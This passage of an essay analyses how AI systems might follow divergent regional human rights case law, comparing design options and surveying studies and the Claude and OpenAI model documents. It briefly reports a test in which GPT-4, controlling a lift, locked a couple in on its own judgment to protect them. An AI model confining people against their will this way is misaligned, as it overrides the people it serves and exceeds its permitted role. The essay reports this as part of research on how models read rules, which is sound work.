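Suppose the plan is a mine on land whose indigenous occupants have refused consent, and that the European Court would have a 5% chance of finding a violation and the Inter-American Court a 95% chance. A model trained on both courts' rulings would blend the two probabilities. By Groppi and Lecis Cocco-Ortu's count, about 98% of the training cases would be European, so the blended estimate would be 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 95%, or about 7%. The system would then go ahead with a plan that the Inter-American Court would almost certainly condemn. The real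 mix would vary by subject, since few European judgments concern indigenous land, but a blended estimate would still match neither court.

Developers could avoid this by labelling each ruling with the court that made it. The model would then predict each court's rulings separately, and the developers would have to choose which prediction to use.

The European Court let Ireland restrict abortion and rejected a complaint against Italy's more liberal law, so even with labels, a classifier would mark both policies as compliant and give no reason to prefer either. The rulings also concern the duties of states, and a state's duty to marry a couple does not establish what a private company's assistant owes them. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that they are extending human rights law beyond states, although some countries, mainly in Europe, already apply constitutional rights directly to private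 parties.

### Who chooses the court?

In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (July 2026), Google researchers Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran call for "conflict-resolution rules" that would stop AI agents from balancing clashing rights on their own. The rules would, for instance, refer an agent to case law or to frameworks suited to the local culture. The researchers recognise that legal cultures rank the same rights differently, but they do not say which culture's case law an agent should consult.

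In their experiment, two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, assessed 100 simulated failures by AI agents, once using a list of human rights and once using a list of risks drawn from government and company policies. When an agent wrongly advised that a surgical suture could be patented, the models recommended disclaimers and a patent lawyer under the risk list. Under the human rights list, they also considered whether a patent would keep the device from poorer patients. This suggests that human rights can broaden what a system considers, but the experiment did not test what happens when two rights conflict.

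*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) discusses which place's law an AI system should follow. It could be the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. These places can easily fall under different courts. Suppose a Canadian company uses an American developer's model, running on servers in Ireland, to plan a large mine in Kenya. Ireland falls under the European Court, which does not generally require the local community's consent, while Kenya falls under the African system, which does require it for a project with a major impact. Canada and the United States answer only to the Inter-American Commission.

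Kolt and colleagues also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose. A government that rejects its regional court would not choose that court's case law, and a user such as a mining company would choose the weakest standard available. Developers have no mandate from the people affected. National courts have a better claim, since they already decide which law applies to cross-border disputes, but they rule long after an agent has acted.

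*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that each AI developer set up an internal court, with perhaps five to seven full-time members, instead of relying on existing courts. Users would flag doubtful responses, outsiders could submit arguments, and the court would publish reasoned decisions for later models to learn from. This would give each company a single adjudicator fairly quickly, but two companies' courts could still reach opposite results. The members would also be interpreting their company's own rules, so they would have no obligation to follow the Strasbourg or San José courts.

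### Five designs and four requests

The practical differences are easiest to see in questions from particular users. A same-sex couple asks whether they have a human right to marry. A healthy woman who is ten weeks pregnant asks whether she has a right to an abortion. A cartoonist asks whether a state may punish satire of a prophet. A mining company asks whether it needs herders' consent to dig an open-pit mine on their ancestral land.

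| Design | Marriage | Abortion on request | Satire | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One court for everyone (here, the European Court) | No, but a right to legal recognition | No, though states may allow it | Yes, if it is an abusive attack likely to stir up intolerance | Not generally |
| The user's region | Americas: yes, under an advisory opinion. Europe: recognition only. Africa: no ruling | Americas: undecided. Europe: no. Africa: the treaty lists grounds, and request alone is not one | Americas: no advance ban; later fines undecided. Europe: sometimes. Africa: no ruling from the African Court or Commission | Americas and Africa: yes, if the impact is major. Europe: not generally |
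| Only what all three systems share | No shared right | No shared right, and no duty to ban it | No shared rule on insult | No shared rule on consent |
| The most protective ruling | Yes | No ruling grants it | Depends on whether believers have a right against insult | Yes, if the impact is major |

In the remaining design, the system would report the disagreement by giving every user, wherever they live, all the regional answers in the second row.

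Applying one court's case law to every user is simple and consistent, but the answers depend on which court the developers choose. A system that followed the European Court would tell a same-sex couple in Quito that they had no right to marry, although Ecuador's Constitutional Court has held that they have one. A system that followed the Inter-American Court would tell a same-sex couple in Warsaw that they had a right to marry, which no European court would enforce.

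Following the case law of the user's region fits how the courts' powers work. A couple who moved from Quito to Warsaw would get a different answer, as they would if they asked a good lawyer in each city. This design is weakest when an action affects people in another region, as with the Canadian company's mine. It also depends on knowing where the user is, which is difficult when people travel or hide their location.

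Limiting an AI system to what all three human rights systems share protects developers from the charge of imposing one region's values on another. But it also excludes any right that one of the three has not addressed. If developers counted only the human rights systems that have addressed a question, the common core would include a duty to recognise same-sex couples, which the European and Inter-American Courts have both found. The size of the common core therefore depends on how developers treat silence, which the case law does not settle.

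Following the most protective ruling works well for the couple, because courts set minimums and states can usually go further without breaking any rule. But on marriage it means relying on an advisory opinion over binding judgments, so users might overestimate how firmly the law supports them. This approach helps the pregnant woman little, because no ruling grants her claim, and it gives no way to rank the rulings on abortion or satire if both sides have rights at stake.

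Reporting the disagreement among the three systems is the most accurate design, but it is also the least convenient. A woman who needs a decision this week may not want to read the case law of all three regions. A sensible AI system would start with the law that applies to her and mention other regions only where their case law helps, for example if she is planning to bring a test case.

### Stating the law, giving an opinion and acting

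The best design also depends on what the user wants the system to do. If the couple in Warsaw ask what the law is, the system should explain that the European Court requires Poland to recognise their relationship legally but not to let them marry, and that Poland has not introduced civil partnerships. It can add that the Inter-American Court goes further but has no authority over Poland. It should also distinguish between a court that has rejected a claim and one that has never heard it.

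The couple might instead ask whether they *should* be allowed to marry. No ruling settles that question, because courts decide what a treaty requires, and people can reasonably think it requires too little or too much. An AI system that adopted the local ruling as its own opinion would favour same-sex marriage in Quito and be indifferent to it in Warsaw, which would be hard to defend as honest. It could still use the courts' reasoning, such as the argument that a separate legal label carries a stigma, which is worth considering anywhere.

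An agent that acts for a user must decide whether to submit the form, not just describe the disagreement. This is easier than it seems for three of the four requests, because no regional court is known to have required a state to forbid same-sex marriage, early abortion or religious satire. An agent that fills in a marriage application, finds a clinic abroad or edits a cartoon is therefore not acting against the case law, although it may be helping the user break national law. The user usually bears that risk, which can be extreme. In the Nigerian state of Kano, the law prescribes death for abusing the Prophet Muhammad, so an agent there should make sure the cartoonist understands the danger before it publishes anything.

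The mine is different because the main harm falls on people who are not using the system. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues suggest that agents give extra weight to harm that is hard to reverse and to people already at a disadvantage. Both considerations apply strongly here, because nobody can restore a pasture after an open pit has destroyed it, and herders without legal title are poorly placed to defend themselves. This is a good reason to use the stricter standard wherever the company is based, and a company breaks no European rule by obtaining consent that European law does not require. At the least, an agent should not submit a licence application that leaves out the herders' refusal.

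### Users without a ruling, or with a government that rejects the court

More than half of the world's people live in Asia, and most of the continent is outside all three human rights systems. An AI system that followed the user's regional court would have no case law to apply there. It would also have no ruling to follow if a same-sex couple in Nairobi asked about marriage, or a woman in Lima asked about abortion on request.

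Where a regional court has not ruled, developers could have the system use national law or UN human rights treaties that the user's state has ratified. The system could also cite a ruling from another region, but it would have to state clearly which region the ruling comes from. The couple in Nairobi might find it useful to know that the Inter-American Court has accepted an argument like theirs. It would be wrong to tell them that this gives them a right to marry in Kenya, or that the lack of an African Court ruling means Kenya may refuse.

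Some governments have legally left their regional court, while others remain bound by it but do not comply. The European Court has no jurisdiction over what Russia has done since 16 September 2022, so a Russian user cannot rely on it for a new complaint. In Kenya, the system should tell an Ogiek family that the African Court has ordered the state to return their land and that the state has not done so. The family might expect help that no official would provide if the system told them only about the order. If it instead gave only the government's position, any government could reduce the rights that the system told citizens they had by announcing that it disagreed with a judgment.

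Venezuela is a harder case because the state and the Inter-American Court disagree about whether it ever left. The AI system cannot follow both, but it can explain the dispute and what each position would mean for the user.

### What tests of AI models have found

Researchers have not yet tested these designs, but they have tested how models respond when a government limits human rights. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They varied the severity of the restriction and whether there was an emergency, and translated each scenario from English into seven other languages. They scored the models' answers from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

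Models often answered the same scenario differently in different languages. Most were considerably more willing to accept restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5's average score was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Scores also shifted substantially depending on whether a short instruction cast the model as a defender of individual rights or of government authority. Models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones.

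The effect of language is a serious flaw in an AI system meant to follow the user's region. People write in Spanish in both Madrid and Lima, which belong to different human rights systems, and two users in the same city may write in different languages even though the same law applies to both.

Samway and colleagues repeated the test with scenarios based on the European Convention and found a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.66, so the pattern does not depend only on the wording of the Universal Declaration. But this correlation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and they did not compare the models' answers with the European Court's rulings.

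The models were also old. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have replaced, so the scores say little about current systems. Two later studies used more recent ones:

- Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, put 1,124 questions to four models between November 2025 and February 2026. Experts judged 73.1% of ChatGPT 5.1's answers to be in line with the Universal Declaration, against 50.3% for Fanar 2, a Qatari model, 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45.4% for Grok 4.1.
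- Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, tested legal reasoning about the right to water. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored roughly 50% to 57% overall, and their results varied a good deal when the researchers repeated the test.

In the first of these studies, experts marked Grok and Gemini as misaligned for supporting the detention of someone who had made credible death threats but had not acted on them. The Universal Declaration prohibits arbitrary detention, but the European Convention expressly allows some detention to prevent an offence. A model that followed Strasbourg case law could therefore be marked as misaligned. The second study relies mainly on UN treaties and UN committee guidance. No known published test checks whether a model can tell the three regional systems apart.

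An AI system can reach different answers even when it follows a single rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people or let them come to harm. GPT-4 locked a couple in to protect them from an epidemic. When told that time had passed, it let them out because confinement might now do more harm than good.

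In a larger experiment with 5,000 scenarios, He and colleagues found that models agreed more often on whether a response followed a rule when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or told the models how to interpret them. This would help a developer who had already chosen a court, but it would not make the choice neutral, because methods of interpretation can favour one side. An instruction to keep to a treaty's original meaning would support Judge Vio Grossi's dissent on the words "men and women", while one to follow its broader purpose would support the majority in OC-24/17.

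People who rate answers during training have a similar freedom. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the discretion of judges and finds that raters often use it arbitrarily. Unlike judges, who have to give reasons and can be corrected by a higher court, raters usually just mark one answer as better.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

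Neither company is known to tell its models to follow a particular human rights court. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, whose current version dates from January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lists values for the model to weigh when they conflict, including privacy, equal treatment, political freedom, self-determination and "the rule of law, justice systems, and legitimate authority". The list is in no particular order and does not specify whose law counts. The constitution also sets seven absolute prohibitions, on matters such as weapons of mass destruction, but none covers the four requests.

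Its rules on honesty are more useful here. Under them, Claude should offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views, but giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy counts as a breach of honesty. Claude may also answer within a framework that is clear from the context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, so it can explain what the European Court requires without presenting it as a moral judgement.

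In March, the international lawyer Yuval Shany (2026) criticised Claude's constitution in *In Claude We Trust?* for never mentioning human rights, although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration. The current constitution's values overlap with some human rights but do not clearly include others, such as personal liberty and freedom of religion. Mor, Abend and colleagues argue at greater length in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that human rights would give Claude a common language across legal and geographical settings. They also want the absolute prohibitions to cover serious human rights harms.

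The criticism about missing rights is persuasive, because a model that has to weigh a satire against believers' interests should have freedom of religion on its list. The argument about a common language is weaker for contested questions, because the regional courts already share that language and still disagree. Adding the words "human rights" to Claude's constitution would not settle whether the couple in Warsaw had a right to marry.

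OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The company announced a new version on 29 October in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that the new version adds default rules on social norms and on supporting human agency. These rules could conflict. In a town where most people reject same-sex couples, local norms might favour discouraging such a couple, while supporting their agency would mean helping them understand their options and decide for themselves.

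Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec dealt with rights and law more directly. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, quotes a February 2025 rule to "comply with applicable laws", which doesn't specify which country's laws apply. In the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI called human safety and human rights "paramount" to its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

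In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also explains why it does not want to settle such cases itself. It argues that if it trained models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Choosing one human rights court for every user would come close to that.
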